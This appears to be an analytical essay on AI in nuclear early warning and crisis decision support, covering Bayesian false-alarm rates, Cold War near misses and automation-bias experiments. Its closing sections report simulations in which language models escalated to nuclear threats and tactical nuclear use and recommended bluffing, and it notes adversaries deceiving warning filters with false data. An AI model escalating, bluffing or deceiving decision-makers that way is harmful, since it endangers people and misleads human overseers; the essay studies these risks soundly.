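Even an excellent warning system can be wrong most of the times it reports a nuclear attack, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It starts with the prior, the probability of an attack before the warning arrived, expressed as odds. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning would be during an attack than without one:

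odds of an attack after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a warning is 1,000 times as likely when there is an attack as when there is not. If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 occasions will include, on average, one attack that produces a warning and about ten false warnings. The probability that a given warning is real is therefore 1 in 11, or 9 per cent. In a severe crisis with a prior probability of 1 in 100, 10,000 occasions will include 100 attacks and still about ten false warnings, so the probability is 91 per cent.

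| Probability before the warning | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 | Likelihood ratio 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

AI that made false warnings ten times rarer would move a leader one column to the right in the table. There would be fewer false warnings, and the leader would be right to believe each warning more if the likelihood ratio really is 10,000. But if developers have overestimated the ratio because their tests left out the conditions of a crisis, the leader might put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent when it is really 9 per cent.

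Even the lower prior is high for most circumstances, because the relevant prior is the chance that an attack has begun in the last few minutes. Suppose a two-week crisis has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear attack that could come at any moment. Two weeks contain about 1,000 periods of 20 minutes, so the prior for any one of them is about 1 in 10,000. American records from 1979 and 1980 also give reason for caution. They show 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year, all prompted by false alarms. If the probability of a real attack had been 1 per cent a year, only about one conference in 270 would have concerned a real attack.

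A prior of 1 in 100 requires more specific evidence, such as intelligence that the rival is preparing to launch. Software might supply that too. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its engine to uncover "predictive threat behaviors". If the engine uses a rival's radio traffic and troop movements to forecast an attack, and then reports a possible launch, a leader may treat the forecast as the prior and the launch report as new evidence. But if the forecast also made the software more likely to classify an ambiguous track as a missile, the leader has counted the same evidence twice.

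Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, have a broader objection to prediction. According to CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?*, strategists regarded Cold War radars and satellites as stabilising because they detected attacks after launch and did not try to predict them. Another chapter of the project, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, lists predictive capability as a risk factor and gives AI decision support as its example. Leaders can misread an accurate report of a launch, by mistaking a test or research rocket for an attack, for example, but the launch has at least already happened. An accurate forecast lets a leader strike before the rival has done anything irreversible.

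### Why fewer false tracks may not mean fewer false alarms

Nearly all of the 1,200 false events per real one that Sodders calls "false alarms" are false tracks that never reach anyone senior. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers dismissed 143 of 147 possible threats to North America without a threat assessment conference. The tracks that are easiest for a filter to remove are probably also the easiest for an officer to dismiss, and the dangerous ones are more likely to be among the 20 per cent that the filter leaves.

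A filter for sensor tracks might have stopped only one of the four warnings that reached a threat assessment conference, the one caused by a piece of rocket falling out of orbit. Two others arose inside the computer system. The fourth came from a Soviet training launch. A good filter would have kept that warning because the missile was real, and the uncertainty was about what the launch meant. Agahi similarly observes that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether one is a threat.

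The lack of training data is harder to remedy. The Space Force's algorithms learn from operational records, which contain test launches and the missiles of regional wars, but no attack by hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Developers can simulate one, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can generate synthetic data, but the software would then learn to recognise the attack its developers imagined. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's testing office lacks the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

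A large attack would be easier to detect than a single missile if the filter's errors were independent. With a miss rate of 3.6 per cent, the chance of missing all of ten missiles would be practically zero. But missiles of the same new type have the same flight profile, so a filter that discards one may discard them all. Something unfamiliar can also cause a false alarm if it produces many false tracks at once and their number makes them look like a coordinated attack.

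New weapons are one source of such unfamiliar data. According to ASDNews, the next US warning satellites have to detect missiles whose motors burn faster and dimmer than older ones. Stengel said developers would have to add each new foreign weapon to the training data, which they can do only after someone has observed or modelled it. Changes to the sensors are another source. In April 2026, the Space Force proposed canceling its planned polar warning satellites and relying on large constellations in low and medium orbits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. The same missile looks different from those orbits, so a filter trained on images from geostationary satellites would need new data and new tests.

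An opponent could also cause errors on purpose, either by designing a missile's flight to resemble tracks it knows the filter discards or by breaking into the network and altering the data. A state planning an attack would more likely want to hide a launch than fake one, since few governments would want a nuclear-armed rival to believe wrongly that they had fired. A third party that wanted to provoke a war might try to fake a launch, but it would have to deceive both the satellites and the radars, or the computer that combines their data. False data at that point can make an attack look real on officers' displays, as happened in 1979 when simulated attack data accidentally got into NORAD's computers.

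### What better software could still do

Several of these problems have partial remedies. Stengel said he had "never heard of replacing the human" in this work. An operator with 43 tracks a day can examine each more closely than one with 215, as long as the commander doesn't cut staff in response and the operator doesn't simply defer to the software.

Agahi suggests that AI could also monitor the warning system itself for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor. This may do more for nuclear safety than filtering tracks. A monitor that also covered the computers could have addressed two of the four warnings from 1979 and 1980, those caused by the simulated data and the faulty chip. It would need to run separately from the system it checks, so that one fault could not disable both.

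The other potential benefit is more time for leaders to consider a response, which proponents argue accurate and timely warning would provide. Critics fear that automation will let a conflict escalate before humans can intervene. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out both positions but tests neither for early warning. In the 2013 model of inadvertent war, officers fail to resolve about 40 per cent of submarine alarms in time. If AI halved the 3.5 minutes that officers need on average, that figure would fall to 16 per cent. One extra minute of warning would reduce it to 30 per cent.

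Faster computers alone would not halve the time, because people spend most of the 3.5 minutes checking reports and talking to one another. The Pentagon's target for displaying data is only two to five seconds. AI would save more time by finding the cause of an anomaly than by displaying it sooner.

### Whether weaker warning systems would gain more

A country with a poor warning system has more errors to correct, but software can't classify what no sensor has detected. IEEE Spectrum's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) examined what Russia's satellites could see when its radar detected the Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The satellites could reliably show that no attack was coming from American land-based missiles, but not whether US submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific had fired. Russia's radar network had gaps too. Better software would not have filled those gaps, but satellites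 that covered the oceans could have shown Russian leaders that no US missiles had been launched.

That account is more than 25 years old, but Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, still found technical shortfalls in Russia's early warning. He also showed how a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind a Russian radar. The explosion's X-rays would ionise a layer of air 60 to 80 kilometres up, and that layer would absorb the radar's signal. AI might usefully recognise that the radar was blind, but it could not recover the missing data.

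China is still building its system of radars and infrared satellites, so it could design the software and sensors together, with fewer old machines and habits to work around. But it has fewer years of recorded launches to train and test a filter on, and its officers have had less practice at dismissing false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation warns that China's move towards launch on warning will create more opportunities for false signals and technical faults to cause escalation.

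While most Chinese warheads remain in storage, false alarms are unlikely to cause a launch, however often they occur. But if AI improves warning, China may trust its sensors enough to keep missiles ready to fire on their evidence. AI might then increase the danger from false alarms even if it cut their number by 80 per cent, because weapons would be ready to launch when one occurred.

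## Replaying Cold War near misses with AI in the system

Warning filters are trained mainly on ordinary missile launches, so the best evidence on how AI would handle an apparent nuclear attack comes from near misses. These are past incidents in which error or misreading moved a state measurably closer to using nuclear weapons. In a replay, an analyst imagines AI somewhere in the system during one of these incidents and works out what would have changed.

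### How a replay works

The analyst first establishes what went wrong and what officers and leaders could have known at the time. The analyst then decides what role the AI would have had, such as filtering sensor data, monitoring the warning system for faults or advising the people who assessed the warning. The analyst needs both answers to judge whether the AI would have removed the error, missed it or made it worse.

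The imagined AI may use only information that its developers could have had the day before the incident. A modern filter might recognise the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983, but only because engineers have since studied them. The verdicts in this table follow that rule and are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Incident | What went wrong | What pointed to the error | Likely effect of AI |
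|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Echoes from the moon looked like missiles | No predicted impact points | A filter would probably have missed the error |
| US debate on Cuba, October 1962 | Advisers urged air strikes without knowing that Soviet warheads were on the island | Nothing that Washington had detected | Unclear; depends on the AI's training |
| Moorestown radar, October 1962 | A test tape ran just as a satellite rose | No explosion in Florida | A monitor could have removed the error |
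| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulated attack reached live screens | Sensors showed no launches | A monitor could have removed the error; an adviser could have made it worse |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip sent out false missile counts | Sensors showed no launches, and screens disagreed | A simple check could have removed the error; an adviser could have hidden the clues |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds looked like launches | Only five missiles, from a new system | A filter would probably have missed the error |
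| Able Archer, November 1983 | Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack | NATO's intentions, which Moscow could not observe | Soviet AI could have made the error worse |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Notice of a research launch did not reach Russian radar crews | The notice itself | Search software could have removed the error |

### When the moon and the sun looked like missiles

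On 5 October 1960, the new US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular version, in which the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and adds that accounts differ on whether the officers stayed calm or came close to panic. But according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues), a once-secret history written for the Pentagon, the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

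The station had been in service for five days. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that its specification required it to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had thought of the moon. A learned filter would have had the same gap, because its developers could have trained it only on simulated missiles and a few days of real data. Software that flagged anything unfamiliar might have helped, although much of what such a new station detected would have been unfamiliar.

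More equipment would have been a more reliable fix. The Air Force had planned to give Thule tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but a spending limit delayed them. Builders started the first one in the same month as the moon alarm and finished it in July 1961. Meanwhile, engineers solved the problem within weeks by changing how the existing radar screened echoes.

The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm 23 years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight. But IEEE Spectrum calculated that, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

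Petrov later said the computer gave its warning the "highest" confidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). He doubted it for two reasons from outside the satellite data. He believed that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he also knew the system was new and relatively untested.

A learned filter would probably have failed here too. The Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year, so the training data would have contained few equinox reflections, if any. A program that calculated the sun's position could have warned Petrov that the satellite was pointed almost straight at a reflection. Such a program needs only geometry, not AI, but someone had to realise that the sun's position mattered. After the incident, the Soviet Union apparently used another satellite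 to watch the same fields from a different angle, and engineers later added software to filter out such reflections.

An AI adviser might have agreed with Petrov that the five missiles were a false alarm if its developers had taught it that an American attack would be massive. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests instead that AI might have taken them for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Both are plausible, and we can't tell from the historical record which is right.

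Petrov's decision may also have mattered less than the popular version suggests. In that version, which The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) follows, he alone stopped a retaliatory launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and a co-author of the IEEE Spectrum article, argues that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and would not have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. The computer sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three more command centres stood between Petrov's bunker and a decision. Podvig thinks that, at worst, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate.

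Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the system's designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. He accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. But if Podvig is right about Soviet plans, an AI that wrongly confirmed the attack in Petrov's place would have raised the alert level without starting a war. The same mistake would be far more dangerous in a country that launches on warning.

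### False data behind the sensors

Other false alarms came from the warning computers themselves. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that someone had put a test tape of such a launch into the computers just as a satellite rose over the horizon. When the operators rechecked the data, it seemed to confirm the attack. NORAD realised its mistake only when nothing exploded. A monitor that tracked when tests were running could have linked the alarm to the test tape at once.

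A simulated attack caused a larger alert on 9 November 1979. Press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong training tape. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that they could not reproduce the failure.

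Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, then a White House official and later defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

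The effect of AI in this case would have depended on which data it received. An AI monitor that compared the screens with data from the satellites and radars could have exposed the false data sooner than the officers did. But an AI adviser given only the data on the screens might have confidently confirmed the attack, since developers would have used simulations much like this one to train it to recognize a Soviet attack.

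### June 1980 minute by minute

Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs the next false alerts from declassified records. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own analysis was correct, but its staff had no screen showing the outgoing messages.

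The first sign came on 28 May, when one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000, for about six seconds. Nobody called a conference. The alert of 3 June lasted 33 minutes. Sources disagree on some of the times, and the ones given here follow Podvig's reconstruction.

| Time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
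| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC tells crews to stop their engines but stay in the aircraft |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
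| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

At one point, a screen showed that 220 missiles had already hit the United States. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

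Even so, the alert went on for half an hour after NORAD's first all-clear. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, because he sees no good reason to have called either conference if everyone already knew the data were false.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false numbers returned. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although it knew the system had been producing errors. NORAD formally declared there was no attack, and the conference ended about four minutes after the first false reading. SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

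Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had checklists based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that assumption also shaped what they considered sound judgement. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Even if an AI had put the chance of a false alarm at 99 per cent, the crews might still have started their engines, because the instructions applied to any indication, however doubtful.

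AI could also have removed the clues that helped the officers. The numbers on the screens on 3 June were all made up of twos and zeros, and they made little sense as an attack. A program that turned them into a fluent summary, such as "submarine strike followed by a large land-based attack", would have made them more believable. If it had sent every command post the same summary, officers would not have noticed that the numbers differed between posts. Podvig argues that if a sophisticated algorithm had produced the assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the algorithm reached it.

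The actual repairs needed no AI. NORAD added a screen that showed its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test its lines. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, in most circumstances, before alerting crews. Any proposal to use AI against this kind of fault should be compared with checks like these, which are cheaper and easier to understand.

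People still disagree about how dangerous the alerts were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and called starting the engines prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape. But GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, said in 1985 testimony that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The danger depended largely on how the Soviet Union would have reacted. After the 1979 alert, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors carried "a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start their own, a US official could not rule it out.

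Hart and Goldwater also doubted that the officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. An AI that learned from June 1980 to distrust sudden, inconsistent missile counts might do even worse, and an attacker who knew this could send such data deliberately.

### Correct observations with the wrong explanation

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which it practised a nuclear attack on Soviet forces. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a real one. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had said that the agency's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018). *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*, by Jones and Hoffman, reports that during the exercise Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood ready around the clock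 with nuclear bombs on board.

According to Brookings, the Soviet observers saw NATO crews load warheads onto aircraft but could not tell that the warheads were dummies. Soviet AI that searched radio traffic and troop movements for signs of an attack would have found more such signs, because a realistic exercise is meant to resemble preparations for a real attack. If its developers had followed Andropov's instruction not to miss an attack, they would have set it to accept many false alarms.

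AI might have done more good on the American side. When US intelligence detected the Soviet preparations, an Air Force general, Leonard Perroots, recommended that the United States not respond in kind. A later US review found that Washington might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". Software that collected signs of Soviet fear could have drawn attention to the danger earlier, but only if it treated fear as a possible explanation for the preparations instead of counting every alerted aircraft as a threat.

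The Norwegian rocket of January 1995 is the most favourable case for AI. The rocket was real, so a good sensor filter would still have reported it. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, part of a study of the northern lights, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. Software that compared new tracks with announced launches could have identified the rocket within seconds. A shared database would have worked just as well if someone had entered the notice. Language models would be useful where notices arrive in different formats and languages, or sit unread in another ministry's files.

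### Whether AI would have chosen escalation

Brookings makes the best-known argument from these cases. It imagines that AI in 1962 and 1983 had been trained on the doctrine of the day and given the authority to launch nuclear weapons or strike first. In October 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could show that the missiles lacked warheads. Brookings argues that AI trained on those ideas might well have chosen to attack. Kennedy, who had seen combat and watched the Bay of Pigs invasion fail, chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy.

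The Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous than Washington knew. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December 1962, and US intelligence did not detect them there. AI working from the same intelligence would have underestimated the risk of launching an air strike unless it allowed for undetected weapons. AI in Washington also could not have helped aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, implied in a talk published by the National Security Archive that the submarine's captain could have used a nuclear torpedo against US forces on the night of 27 October.

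One reply to Brookings is that AI only needs to advise. An AI adviser in 1983 could have told Petrov that the sun was in line with the satellite and left the decision to him. Brookings accepts that AI can check human thinking and that very good AI might recommend restraint, perhaps better than some people would. Its argument is therefore strong against giving AI the power to launch, which few people propose, but much weaker against using AI as an adviser.

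Advice can also do harm if it adds to a mistaken consensus. In 1962, AI advice in favor of air strikes would have made it harder for Kennedy to refuse the people recommending them, while advice in favor of a blockade might have made it easier. The advice a military got would depend on how it trained the system. A model trained on a wide range of writing will have learned from many critics of nuclear doctrine, but a military could train it further on its own plans and manuals.

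In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate the Cuban Missile Crisis. Some AI agents wrote and supervised the simulation, while others played the United States and the Soviet Union over 13 days. The simulated crisis ended peacefully but with tense relations, as the real one did in 1962. When the researchers made Kennedy a consistent hardliner, the simulation ended in limited conflict.

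This is weak evidence that AI would have kept the peace. The researchers told the system to reproduce the Cuban missile crisis, which gave the models a known outcome to aim for. They also adjusted their instructions after seeing earlier results, and the supervising agent could introduce events to correct any departure from the storyline. The score for similarity to the historical decisions also did not distinguish well between the original version and the one in which Kennedy was a hardliner. On one measure, it fell only from 53.5 to 50.9, even though the hardliner version ended in fighting.

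### Why the past cases cannot settle the question

Every attack warning in the near misses on this list was false. A program that always answered "false alarm" would have been right each time, but it would be useless as a warning system. Replaying these cases can show how AI might wrongly confirm an attack, but not how often it would miss a real one.

Hindsight makes AI look better than it would have been, because it is easy to imagine a program that checks for a cause we already know. At Thule, the program would have needed a check for radar echoes from the moon, and in 1983 it would have needed one for sunlight reflected off clouds near the equinox. A fair comparison assumes a system whose designers did not know which fault would come next.

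The cases are also a small and unusual sample. They come from countries that later disclosed them, mainly the United States, and the list is still growing. Journalists did not know about the alert of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published a memo to Carter in 2012. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, which the Archive released later, describes how William Odom took a call about a submarine missile off Oregon and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. Much less is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

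Language models raise a further problem for these replays because their training data includes accounts of the incidents. A model that recommends restraint when given a scenario with five missiles, a new satellite system and a lone Soviet officer may simply have recognised the Petrov incident, even if his name has been removed.

### A fairer test

A better experiment would use many disguised incidents. The designers would change the countries, numbers and technology, then ask each model whether it recognised the case and discard any it did. They would also include scenarios in which the attack was real, some of them small attacks and some preceded by faulty data. Participants would receive the evidence minute by minute and have to decide before time ran out.

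Trained officers would serve as controls. Some teams would work alone, some with AI, and some with a simple program that compared what the screens showed with the sensor data, like the check SAC adopted after June 1980. Without the last group, researchers might credit AI with a benefit that ordinary software could provide.

The experiment would also need far more cases than the historical record contains. Suppose that officers without AI believe 10 per cent of false alarms, and that AI reduces this to 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 140 false alarms in each group to detect the difference reliably. They would have to count missed attacks separately, because a state with secure submarines could still retaliate after dismissing a real warning, whereas believing a false one could start a war.

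Nobody appears to have published a test that combines all of these features. Jensen and colleagues come closest to disguising the historical cases. Their experts rewrote 151 situations from research on nuclear policy and past crises so that they no longer described a particular case. Eight language models answered several versions of each, five times per version, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases, so a single replay with a single model proves little. But the benchmark has no correct answers and no human teams, and its escalation scenarios are about how far a state should go, not whether a warning is real.

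A separate survey experiment put 113 people in a position like Petrov's, in which an AI system reported a likely attack but sensor data they could read suggested otherwise. It then gave the task to two language models. The experiment was designed to measure automation bias, which is only one part of the problem.

Armed forces could run the full test without touching their live warning systems. In September 1980, NORAD opened a computer centre where engineers could test changes before putting them into service. The centre was physically and electrically separate from NORAD's headquarters.

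## Whether AI advice helps leaders in a crisis

In most of the Cold War near misses, officers only had to decide whether an attack was real. A leader in a crisis also has to work out why a rival is moving its missiles, what it will do next and which response might persuade it to stop. Decision support software summarises, assesses or recommends while a human makes the decision. Language models have extended it to these questions because they can process diplomatic reports as well as sensor data. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tests how such models behave in simulated crises. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that human strategists already use models for advice.

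### How advice could help

Suppose that during a border war, satellites show a rival moving mobile missiles out of their bases, and the leader has two hours to respond. Staff must first compare satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from embassies. Agahi warns that analysts may struggle to process such information quickly enough in a crisis. If software cuts the time they need to prepare a briefing from 90 minutes to 30, the leader has 90 minutes to think instead of 30. After a warning of a missile attack, when the leader may have only ten minutes in all, the same software might save just a minute or two.

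A model could then suggest alternative explanations. The missiles may be leaving their bases to attack, to hide from an attack the rival fears, or to take part in an exercise. For each one, the model could list the other signs the staff should expect to see, such as crews loading weapons onto bombers, and note which are missing. This would help most when the advisers had already agreed on one explanation and stopped looking for others.

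An AI model could describe the crisis as the rival might see it. Bombers that a government sends to reassure an ally may look to the rival like preparations for a strike. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), crisis bargaining often requires leaders to put themselves in their opponents' shoes, or to slow events down until tempers cool. A model could also help the two governments communicate by translating messages quickly and pointing out phrases that the other side might read as an ultimatum.

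### How the same help could fail

The time AI saves makes a crisis safer only if leaders use it to think. Suppose the leader in the example used the faster briefing to respond after one hour instead of two. The leader would still have only 30 minutes to think, and the rival would have an hour less to explain itself or pull back. Some commanders want faster decisions. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". The general added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, but that would not stop a human from deciding too fast.

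Rival explanations can mislead too. A language model can write a plausible case for almost anything, so a leader can't judge from a list of three explanations how likely each one is. If all three rely on the same faulty report, they share its error.

A model that learned about a rival government from its speeches and doctrine might expect it to be more aggressive than it is. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing their threats. Officials discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions probably never reach the training data. A model that helped leaders with their messages could also make a crisis worse if it recommended bluffing, as language models have done in simulations.

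### How readily people accept the advice

Bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. The survey experiment modelled on Petrov's case tested whether people would follow an AI's advice. Its 113 participants, most of whom reported no relevant expertise, faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment that the researcher had written but that they believed came from an AI trained on military data.

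After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

| What participants had seen | Share who launched | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI advice that had seemed reliable | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
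| AI advice that had failed badly once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

Advice from an AI that seemed reliable more than tripled the share of participants who launched, but the effect disappeared if they had seen the AI fail once before. This suggests that officers could be trained cheaply by letting them see the system fail before they have to rely on it. But the experiment tested only a case where the AI was wrong, and people who had seen it fail might also have ignored a correct warning. The researcher gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also launched more often on AI advice, but those models are too old to be a guide to current ones.

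The survey also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants may have deferred to advice from any source that had been right before. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment that did make that comparison. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed their answers most often for a human described as extensively tested, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI.

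Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI and how much they had used it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. This is plausible, but the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help.

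Soldiers may respond to AI advice differently from civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to civilians.

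Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and interpreted this as too little trust. That figure is doubtful because the researchers meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials they report for cadets are close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). The 45 per cent may therefore include many trials in which participants kept their first answer because it already matched the AI's.

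However, too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Horowitz and Kahn describe a case of too much trust from 2003, in which automated Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft, their operators relied on the automatic settings, and three people died.

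West Point cadets will become officers, but they are not generals or presidents, and identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is much simpler than judging a rival's intentions. The experiments show that training may reduce excessive trust, but we can learn little from them about how a head of government would treat a system that had been right every day for years.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

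Whether AI advice helps also depends on what the models would recommend. The best-known evidence comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Of the 21 games, 12 had an explicit deadline.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended.

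Commentators often quote the result that the models "went nuclear" in 95 per cent of the games, but they disagree about what it means. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies the figure to nuclear threats, while Peters wrote that AI employed nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the conflicts. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield, in the same percentage. Each figure comes to 20 games out of 21, and the results for individual models are consistent with both.

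| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

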